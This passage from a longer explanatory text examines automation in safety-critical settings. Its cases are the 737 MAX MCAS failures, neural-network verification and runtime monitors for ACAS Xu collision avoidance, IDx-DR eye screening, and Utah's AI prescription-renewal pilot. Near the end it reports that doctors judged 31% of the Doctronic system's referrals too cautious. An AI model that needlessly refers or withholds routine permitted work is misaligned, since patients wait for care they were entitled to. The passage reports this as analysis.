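The false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall that was not happening, and caused the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit to show different speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which warnings to believe while the nose kept dropping. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed might have helped, but Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) explains that a software bug had disabled it on aircraft without an optional feature, which Lion Air had not bought.

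The second crash came four months after the FAA described the fault in an emergency directive and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. The flight recorder captured two brief attempts to raise the nose with the electric trim about half a minute before impact. These could work only if the crew had switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

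### How Boeing assessed the risk

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and it classed this failure as "major" in normal flight. The FAA's severity scale allows major failures a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The NTSB found that the classification rested on assumptions about pilots, which Boeing applied to all its models and which followed FAA guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it without unusual skill or strength, trim away the extra force on the controls at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

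For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing classed the failure as "hazardous", with a stricter probability limit of 10⁻⁷. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment met this limit by assuming that the aircraft would be in such manoeuvres only a thousandth of the time. The failure itself could then have a probability of 10⁻⁴, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. As a result, the equipment could be less reliable under the "hazardous" class than under the less serious "major" class. The panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it to calculate failure probabilities was not standard practice.

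Boeing also had to assume how quickly pilots would respond. The FAA told test pilots to wait before correcting a simulated fault, typically for one second to recognise it and three to react, and manufacturers came to treat these four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. The panel found no studies that supported the figures. The three-second reaction time went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

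Pilots' reaction time became more important as Boeing developed MCAS. The system moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. Originally, each movement was limited to 0.6 degrees, so it would have ended after about two seconds, before anyone expected the pilots to respond. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A full movement now took about nine seconds, which is consistent with the nine- and ten-second movements on the accident flights. A pilot who responded in four seconds would face a movement of about 1.1 degrees, and a slower one could face up to 2.5 degrees.

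After the change, Boeing's pilots tried the failure in a simulator again, and Boeing kept the same classification. Boeing told the NTSB that its assessments had included movement to the maximum limit, but AirlineRatings reports that Indonesia's investigators concluded Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. It is clearer that Boeing made the stabilizer move without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots felt the nose drop but did not have to deal with a shaking control column or conflicting instruments.

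Boeing already had evidence that a slow response could be fatal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which two company pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a tightening turn. One pilot, working closely with a colleague, responded in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and design for the "catastrophic" classification. Boeing kept the "hazardous" classification and recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had passed this result to the FAA.

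### Why one sensor was enough

Boeing classed the failure as "major", a category that did not require redundant sensors. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have prohibited the design.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a review that month, engineers and test pilots decided that they did not need to redesign MCAS, because pilots could handle repeated activations with familiar techniques. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved MCAS, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

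Boeing had already fitted a safer version of MCAS to the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column.

The pilots who were supposed to be the fallback knew very little about MCAS. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim function, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. In March 2016, Boeing asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware that Boeing's managers had approved the more powerful version that same day. This account was written by the committee's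 Democratic staff and is harsh on Boeing, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the change, and that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments.

### What the assumption asked of the pilots

The effect of the assumed fallback can be put into numbers. If MCAS activates wrongly at a rate λ, and pilots fail to recover with probability q, the accident rate is

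λ × q

The "major" class allowed a failure rate λ as high as 10⁻⁵ per hour. To keep fatal accidents within the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability q that pilots failed to recover could be no more than 10⁻⁴, so they would have to recover at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. Boeing did not have to state or test such a figure, because the assessment assumed that pilots would respond promptly. The allowed failure rate was 10,000 times the catastrophic limit, compared with at most 100 times for an automatic landing supervised by a pilot.

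Pilots recovered on one of the three flights with a false reading. If q had been 10⁻⁴ and the flights were independent, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would have been about three in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate q precisely, and two of them involved the same aircraft, but they are enough to reject the assumption that q was 10⁻⁴.

The formula also fails to account for a common-cause failure. A single value of q works only if it applies to the failure in question. The sensor that triggered MCAS also caused the misleading warnings, so the pilots were least reliable when MCAS needed correcting. A test pilot who expects the stabilizer to move and has no other problem to handle would have a much lower q than an airline crew in service.

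MCAS itself was fairly simple, but its connections with the sensors, warnings, procedures and crew were complex. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. It also questioned whether methods designed for complicated equipment were enough for a system that includes people.

### Experiments on supervision

Experiments also give reason to doubt that people are a dependable fallback. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something failed, they had to find the cause and order the right repair while controlling the affected equipment by hand. Some worked without help. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed what to do, or one that carried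 out the whole repair once they had confirmed its plan.

Students with an aid performed better and found the work easier. But those with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control. With all three aids, some students accepted wrong diagnoses without checking them properly, and the degree of automation made no clear difference to this.

Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with similar tasks, in which 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another followed a wrong diagnosis. Most had not checked all the information that would have exposed the error. People were more likely to make this mistake if the aid had never failed during their training. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots used aids that identified ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice improved their decisions, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those with no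 aid, especially when the aid also recommended an action.

Onnasch later led the 2014 pooled analysis, mostly of experiments on students, that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined. It found the same general trade-off, in which more automation improved routine performance but made failures harder to manage. However, in an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it coped better with a complete breakdown than people whose aid only gave advice, apparently because they spent more time checking it. The two groups also had different time limits, so the comparison is uncertain.

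These findings only partly explain the MAX accidents. The pilots were flying by hand, and there is little sign that they trusted MCAS too much, since the Lion Air crews had no reason to know it existed. They struggled to work out what was wrong while under pressure. But the experiments show that a person's ability to take over depends on the automation and on earlier experience with its failures, so designers cannot treat that ability as fixed.

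### Whether to rely on a supervisor

Some researchers who study human control of automation conclude from this kind of evidence that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for a high-stakes or safety-critical decision unless it is significantly better than a human at that particular decision. They reason that supervisors become less attentive as a tool becomes more reliable. People keep checking a tool that often fails, and a nearly perfect tool makes so few mistakes that inattention does little harm. The most dangerous tools are those in between, which work well enough that people stop checking them but still fail from time to time.

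The rule applies separately to each part of a task. Designers may automate one part that meets the standard and leave the rest to a person, since it is better to give that person real work than a screen to watch. The main exception is for tools that are plainly imperfect but can use information or find patterns that a person could not, such as those that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. The person must still make the decision, and even then these researchers urge great caution, because complacency may return as the tool improves. Designers can also lower the stakes by restricting what a tool may decide. For example, New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned an automatic system that could accept injury claims but not reject them.

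The rule could exclude tools that help people without outperforming them. The students in the life-support experiment did better with fallible aids than without any. The case for keeping people in charge is also strong when designers cannot foresee every failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits aviation's safety record to human capabilities, and notes that designers, being human, cannot imagine every situation. The crew on the first Lion Air flight landed safely although nobody had told them about MCAS.

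The accidents are a reason to hold the automation to a demanding standard, but not to remove the pilots. Without pilots, MCAS would presumably have crashed all three flights. But engineers designing an aircraft without pilots would have had to class the failure as catastrophic and could not have relied on a single sensor. It would have been safer to design MCAS as if the pilots might not respond in time, while still keeping the pilots.

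### The corrected design and the new rules

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as the first three safety issues in its review. It also appointed independent specialists to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

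The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors. Under the plan an FAA official described to Congress in 2019 (Air101, 2019), MCAS cannot operate if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The difference was far above that threshold on all three flights with a false reading. If the readings differ by less than 5.5 degrees, MCAS can act only once, unless the original problem has completely cleared.

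With two sensors, MCAS cannot tell which one is wrong when they disagree, but it does not need to, because switching it off is close to a safe state. Boeing had classed the loss of MCAS as "minor", with a permitted probability of 10⁻³, because pilots could normally fly without it. The original design failed to make use of this. The new design still relies on the pilots to fly the aircraft, as a fail-passive autopilot does, but it no longer relies on them to overcome a system that counteracts their control inputs.

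The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers of all large American-certified airliners consider every alert a failure could produce when they assume that pilots will respond promptly. It asked the FAA to develop ways to test such assumptions and to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on timing and called for manufacturers to justify the recognition and reaction times they assume for each failure.

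In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA did not revise its general rule on system safety until 2024, when it also replaced its 1988 guidance. An advisory group had recommended changes to the rule in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed them up in 2019. The rule against catastrophic single failures would not have stopped the original MCAS if assessors had still classed an MCAS failure as "major", so the rule's protection depends on how realistically assessors judge what pilots will do.

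## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot on board to notice other traffic. It advises the aircraft which way to turn. If the aircraft follows the advice without waiting for a remote pilot, the decision is fully automated. Engineers originally stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers later trained small neural networks to replace it. These networks have become a standard test for methods of proving that a learned program behaves safely.

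### From a table to 45 networks

To fill the table, engineers modelled how two aircraft might move, and a computer worked out which advice would best reduce the risk of collision without too many needless alerts. The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table lists a score for each of five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

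The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers doubted that certified aircraft computers had enough memory for it. The networks need less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). There is one network for each of the 45 combinations of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 units in six layers. A unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights and constants, about 13,000 in total, until its scores are close to the table's.

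### Why the usual evidence falls short

An engineer who doubts an entry in the table can trace it to the calculation that produced it and correct it without changing the others. A network has no separate entries, and most of its weights affect the advice in many situations, so retraining it to correct one mistake can introduce another elsewhere. Engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, which is also true of a network in a reactor protection system.

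Engineers can compare the network with the table. If each score takes four bytes, 2 gigabytes hold about 100 million situations, and a computer could easily check them all. But the network also gives advice for the infinitely many inputs between the table's points. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification effort that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had handled all of them correctly, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it failed in no more than about one encounter in 500,000.

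A network's advice can also change between very similar inputs. Katz and colleagues tested one network around five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, changing each input value by up to 0.05 on the network's scale could alter the advice, while changes of up to 0.025 could not. The advice has to change somewhere between a distant intruder and a close one, so this is not necessarily a mistake, but engineers need to know whether it changes in the right places.

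### Proving a property by hand

A solver can check whether a network meets a requirement for a whole range of inputs at once. It treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that violates the requirement. If it proves that no such input exists, the network meets the requirement throughout that range.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has one input, the distance x to the intruder in kilometres, and two units:

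a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, x − 6)

The network calculates a margin, m = a − 2b. It advises "clear" if m is positive and a turn otherwise. The engineers require "clear" whenever the intruder is between 4 and 12 kilometres away, so the solver looks for a distance x in that range at which m is zero or less.

Each unit is either active, passing on a positive value, or inactive, passing on zero. Since x is at least 4, x − 2 is always positive, so the first unit is always active and a = x − 2. The second unit could be in either state, so the solver splits the problem into two cases.

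| Second unit | Distance | Margin | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 4 to 6 km | x − 2 | None, because the margin is at least 2 |
| Active | 6 to 12 km | (x − 2) − 2(x − 6) = 10 − x | At 10 km and beyond |

At 11 kilometres the margin is 9 − 2 × 5 = −1, so the network wrongly advises a turn, although it correctly advises "clear" for an intruder at 5 kilometres. If the engineers needed the requirement to hold only from 4 to 9 kilometres, checking the same two cases would prove it, because the margin never falls below 1 in that range.

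### What Reluplex proved in 2017

One of the ten requirements that Katz and colleagues checked applies when the previous advice was a strong left turn and vertical separation will be lost in 20 seconds. It covers intruders 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, within stated ranges of direction, heading and speed, and requires the network to give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The solver takes these ranges and the equations for all 300 units, and searches for an input where another option scores as low or lower.

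With 300 units, each either active or inactive, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their solver, Reluplex, delays splitting as long as possible. It starts from values that may break the rule connecting a unit's input to its output, then repairs them one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits on that unit. Each split narrows the possible values of the other units, and after splitting on about 10% of the units, the solver could often determine the states of the rest.

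The ten requirements produced 171 queries, because some applied to many networks. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed queries took about ten days of computing. Proving the requirement about distant intruders took five and a half hours and 88,520 splits. Reluplex also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and closing fast.

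One counterexample exposed a real fault. If the aircraft have ample vertical separation and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the table. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 counterexamples concerned a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The developers judged these violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the requirement needed correcting rather than the networks.

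Reluplex could not determine whether a network ever advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. That query covered nearly the whole range of distances, directions and speeds, whereas the successful query about distant intruders allowed the heading to vary by only about half a degree. Even if all ten requirements had held everywhere, showing that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions would also require a proof about how the aircraft move.

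A counterexample also gives little idea of how often a network will fail. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports at least 23,547 violations of the "worst score" requirement in one network, with inputs rounded to three decimal places. An ordinary solver would have reported one. To turn such a count into a failure probability, engineers would still need to know how often aircraft meet each of those situations.

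### What the tools can handle in 2026

Solvers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 queries in the current ACAS Xu set, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The set includes the five queries that Reluplex had failed to solve. For one property, Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network and had failed on four of the 45 networks. In 2026 a French tool, PyRAT, proved what appears to be the same property on all 45 in under three seconds each.

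The best tools calculate limits on every unit's output for a whole range of inputs, and split only if those limits are too loose. In the invented example, for distances from 4 to 9 kilometres, a lies between 2 and 7 and b between 0 and 3. Combining the lowest a with the highest b gives a margin of 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which proves nothing. But a and b cannot take those values at the same distance. If the tool keeps both as formulas in x, one split is enough to show that the margin is at least 1. Graphics processors can do this for thousands of cases in parallel.

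The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two image networks with a more complicated design and about 70,000 weights each, although another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Some of the competition's networks had been rewritten to make verification harder without changing what they calculate.

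Pairs of networks with the same design, one wider than the other, allow a more direct comparison. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether small pixel changes could alter each network's answer. The table shows how often it ran out of time.

| Image set and largest change per pixel | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of full brightness | 6.6% | 14.3% |
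| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network made verification much harder in two of the three pairs. The proofs also did not cover many of the images. The standard network in the first row classified 84% of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that small changes to the image would not alter the answer. These results fall far short of the reliability that aviation requires, and they concern only slight variations on known images. As with obstacles on a railway, nobody can define mathematically what every aircraft looks like to a camera.

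Verification tools also make mistakes. On the main benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The competition's organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Assessors would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

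Rounding can also mean that a property proved for a network does not hold on the aircraft. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input could violate a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore needs a margin large enough to cover the onboard computer's rounding errors.

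### Checking the advice instead of the network

Designers can avoid proving everything about a network if a simpler component checks its output. Salako and Muhammad describe such a design for driverless cars. A main channel, which may use neural networks, proposes an action, and a checker either allows it or intervenes. If the checker intervenes, a fallback channel takes over.

In ACAS Xu, the original table could be the fallback, but carrying all of it would defeat the purpose of the networks. The system could instead keep only the parts that cover situations where the solver failed to prove the network's advice acceptable. A monitor could also enforce many requirements directly. For example, a few comparisons of distance, angle and speed are enough to check whether the rule about an intruder close ahead applies. If it does and the network still advises "clear of conflict", the monitor can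 choose the turn with the best score. This works even without a proof that the network obeys the rule, but it protects only against dangers that someone has anticipated and specified.

To meet the required reliability, a monitor might have to catch nearly all of the network's bad advice. Suppose a dangerous encounter arises once in 10,000 flight hours, and the designers want no more than one resulting collision in a billion hours. The system may then fail in no more than one encounter in 100,000. If assessors accept that the network gives bad advice in one encounter in 1,000, the monitor must catch 99% of that advice. The monitor could be much less effective if a faulty sensor misled both it and the network, as happened with MCAS and the pilots of the 737 MAX.

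A safety claim can rest mostly on a monitor if judging an action is much easier than choosing one. For example, the 2025 competition included a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A monitor could measure the distance from the centreline with satellite navigation and stop the aircraft if it strayed too far. The monitor would not need to interpret images, engineers could prove its short program correct by conventional methods, and a stopped aircraft is usually safe. Collision avoidance is much less suited to this approach because the aircraft cannot stop, and judging whether a turn is safe requires predicting what the intruder will do, which is most of the original problem. A monitor complex enough to predict this well would need nearly as much evidence as the system it checks.

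Assessors also have to measure how well the monitor works. Later events may show whether it was right to allow an action, but when it intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to simulate the alternative. The same would apply to an aircraft that turned and passed safely. They also give a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions in which the monitor missed two dangers. That is one miss per 25,000 decisions, but if only 100 of those decisions had called for intervention, the monitor would have missed 2% of the dangers.

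### Estimating reliability situation by situation

As with railway obstacle detectors, an overall failure rate can hide the conditions in which a network performs poorly. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a separate estimate for each situation in the operating domain. They collect the evidence in "shadow mode", in which the learned component runs during normal operation without controlling the system. An ACAS Xu network could, for example, run alongside an existing system while engineers recorded every disagreement between the two.

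The method divides conditions such as rain, wind and time of day into categories, and each combination is a situation. For each one, it records the successes and failures and calculates how uncertain the estimate still is:

uncertainty = W / (number of observations + W)

W sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. It usually equals the number of possible outcomes, which is two here. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. If the two outcomes start out equally likely, the expected failure rate after a run of successes is half the uncertainty.

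Suppose a camera system has succeeded 998 times out of 998 in clear daylight and eight times out of eight on rainy nights. The expected failure rate is 0.1% in daylight and 10% on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1% of operation, the overall rate is about 0.2%, and half of it comes from those nights. Pooling all 1,006 successes would give a rate of about 0.1% and would not show that more data was needed from rainy nights. If the system estimates only a 70% probability of rain, CUBICS splits each observation 70/30 between the two situations.

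Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector for people, bicycles and cars in road scenes, and report that it revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that were not visible in a single rate. They have not tested it on aircraft, but the 45 ACAS Xu networks already divide encounters into situations, and each situation could have its own estimate.

Assessing each situation separately requires more testing. Three conditions with two categories each produce eight situations, and ten such conditions produce 1,024. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without failure for the whole domain, but about 24,000 if it must be shown for each of eight situations. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, so it can still miss a weakness confined to part of one. It usually starts by assuming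 that all failure rates are equally likely, which research on conservative Bayesian inference has shown can be too optimistic.

### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Some existing aviation rules apply to a system regardless of how its software was produced. For example, the FAA forbids catastrophic single failures in large aircraft. If a network's wrong advice could by itself destroy such an aircraft, the network could not depend on one sensor or one computer, even if a solver had proved every property of the network. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker that supplied one of the competition's test problems, expects approval of learned functions to require evidence that they are correct, robust and free of unintended behaviour. Its test problem involves estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts, and one requirement is that the estimate should change in the right direction as the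 sensor readings change. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of the problem's queries.

Regulators are still developing rules specific to machine learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. The agency also planned a public survey on whether people would accept AI systems that make decisions as well as recommendations, and whether human operators must be able to intervene at any time (*Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, money.ro, 2026). In collision avoidance, the ability to intervene would add little safety if the remote pilot had only a few seconds to recognise bad advice and choose a better turn.

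## Medical decisions without a doctor: eye screening and prescription renewal

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. In the trial that supported the decision, the system missed about one case in eight. A reactor protection system that failed that often would not reach SIL 1, the least demanding level in IEC 61508.

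Diabetic retinopathy is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best if it starts early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is an automated system that lets the staff of an ordinary doctor's office do the screening. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to return for screening in 12 months. A specialist examines everyone the system refers, but no expert looks at the eyes of the patients it sends home for a year, so only the decision to send them home is fully automated.

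### The IDx-DR trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report testing IDx-DR on 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. They excluded people who had already been diagnosed with retinopathy, had blurred vision or other symptoms, or had undergone retinal surgery or laser treatment. The results therefore apply to screening people who seem well.

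Employees who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. If the software rejected the pictures, they could try three times, then widen the pupils with drops and try three times more. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures with another camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's results. The trial therefore had an independent reference standard based on better images than the system had.

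IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial. To protect the results, an outside company locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
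| Target set in advance | 85% | 82.5% |
| Patients classified correctly | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Main result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results exceeded their targets, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The trial established that the true sensitivity was above 75% but only suggested that it was above 85%. Partway through the trial, recruiters sought out patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The specificity is corrected for this, and was 89.5% without the correction.

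The analysis left out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The experts had not fully graded 40 of them. If the experts' grades had contradicted the system in all 40 cases, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The system could not get usable pictures for the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Cloudy lenses in patients' eyes were a common reason for missing results. A clinic can send such patients to a specialist, which is a kind of safe state if they go.

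A trial of this size was enough only because the targets were modest. The system can miss the disease only in people who have it, and Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that they needed 149 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most one case in 1,000, they would have needed about 3,000 people with the disease and no misses. If a fifth of patients had the disease, they would have had to enroll about 15,000.

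An almost identical system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. In the trial, which took place in real clinics, the miss rate was more than four times higher. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's own pictures.

### Why one miss in eight could be acceptable

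Of the 500 analysed patients who had not been selected for high blood sugar, 97 (about 19%) had the disease. The table applies the main results to 10,000 patients, assuming that 20% have the disease or, for comparison, 10%.

| Patients with the disease | Detected | Missed | Referred unnecessarily | Correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,744 | 256 | 744 | 7,256 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 872 | 128 | 837 | 8,163 |

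An unnecessary referral takes up a specialist's time and may worry the patient, but the specialist can correct the mistake before any treatment. The missed cases are more serious, and whether they are tolerable depends on what would have happened without the system. An FDA official quoted by Retinal Physician said that about half of patients did not see an eye doctor each year. If doctors found every case in the other half, they would find 1,000 of the 2,000 cases, compared with the system's 1,744. Doctors also miss cases, and earlier studies put the sensitivity of ophthalmologists' examinations at 33% to 73% by the same grading standard.

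The argument resembles the one for emergency automatic landing, where the alternative is usually a crash, but it is weaker for patients who would otherwise have had a thorough examination. A specialist might also notice diseases that IDx-DR was not designed to find. IDx-DR cleared six people with a possible sign of glaucoma.

Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and the system was better at detecting advanced disease. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or 47 of 51 when the experts also counted swelling visible only on the scans. Someone whose milder disease is missed has another chance to be diagnosed a year later. If the system's errors were independent from year to year, only about 33 of the 256 missed patients would be missed again. The real number is probably higher, because whatever caused the first miss may cause another, and many patients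 may not return on time.

### Evidence since the authorisation

The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. Widespread use does not show that the system is accurate, because clinics that rely on it have no routine reason to have experts recheck the patients it clears. At 20% prevalence, a clinic that rechecked 100 cleared patients would expect to find about three missed cases, too few to reliably distinguish its miss rate from one twice as high.

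The trial found no significant differences in accuracy by race, sex or clinic. But it had only about 20 cases of the disease per clinic, so it could have missed large differences.

The evidence that autonomous screening reaches more people is better. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, another 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. It also reports that a rival system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of cases needing referral in 30,405 English screening episodes. This does not prove that EyeArt is better than IDx-DR, because the patients and the reference standards may have differed.

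The camera is part of the operating domain. The FDA's authorisation covered pictures from one Topcon model. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the system's manufacturer ran at eight practices in 2023 for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and covering less of the retina. Other manufacturers run their own trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a system called AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

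### Prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a programme to let an AI system renew prescriptions, with doctors withdrawing in stages. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows this, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state therefore let the programme start without a trial like IDx-DR's.

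The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, the start-up that developed the system. The system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for any of 192 listed drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not start a new treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

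A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current prescription. The system checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
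|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

In phase 1, a doctor can stop a bad renewal. British European Airways introduced automatic landing in a similar way, while pilots could still see the runway and take over. In phase 2, the patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor reads the case.

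Doctronic has said that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a paper on 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. Doctronic's own scientists wrote it, and nobody had independently reviewed it by July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Results from the programme's first five months were less impressive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic appears to have sought a second opinion only when the first doctor objected, so this step could only raise the agreement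 rate. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

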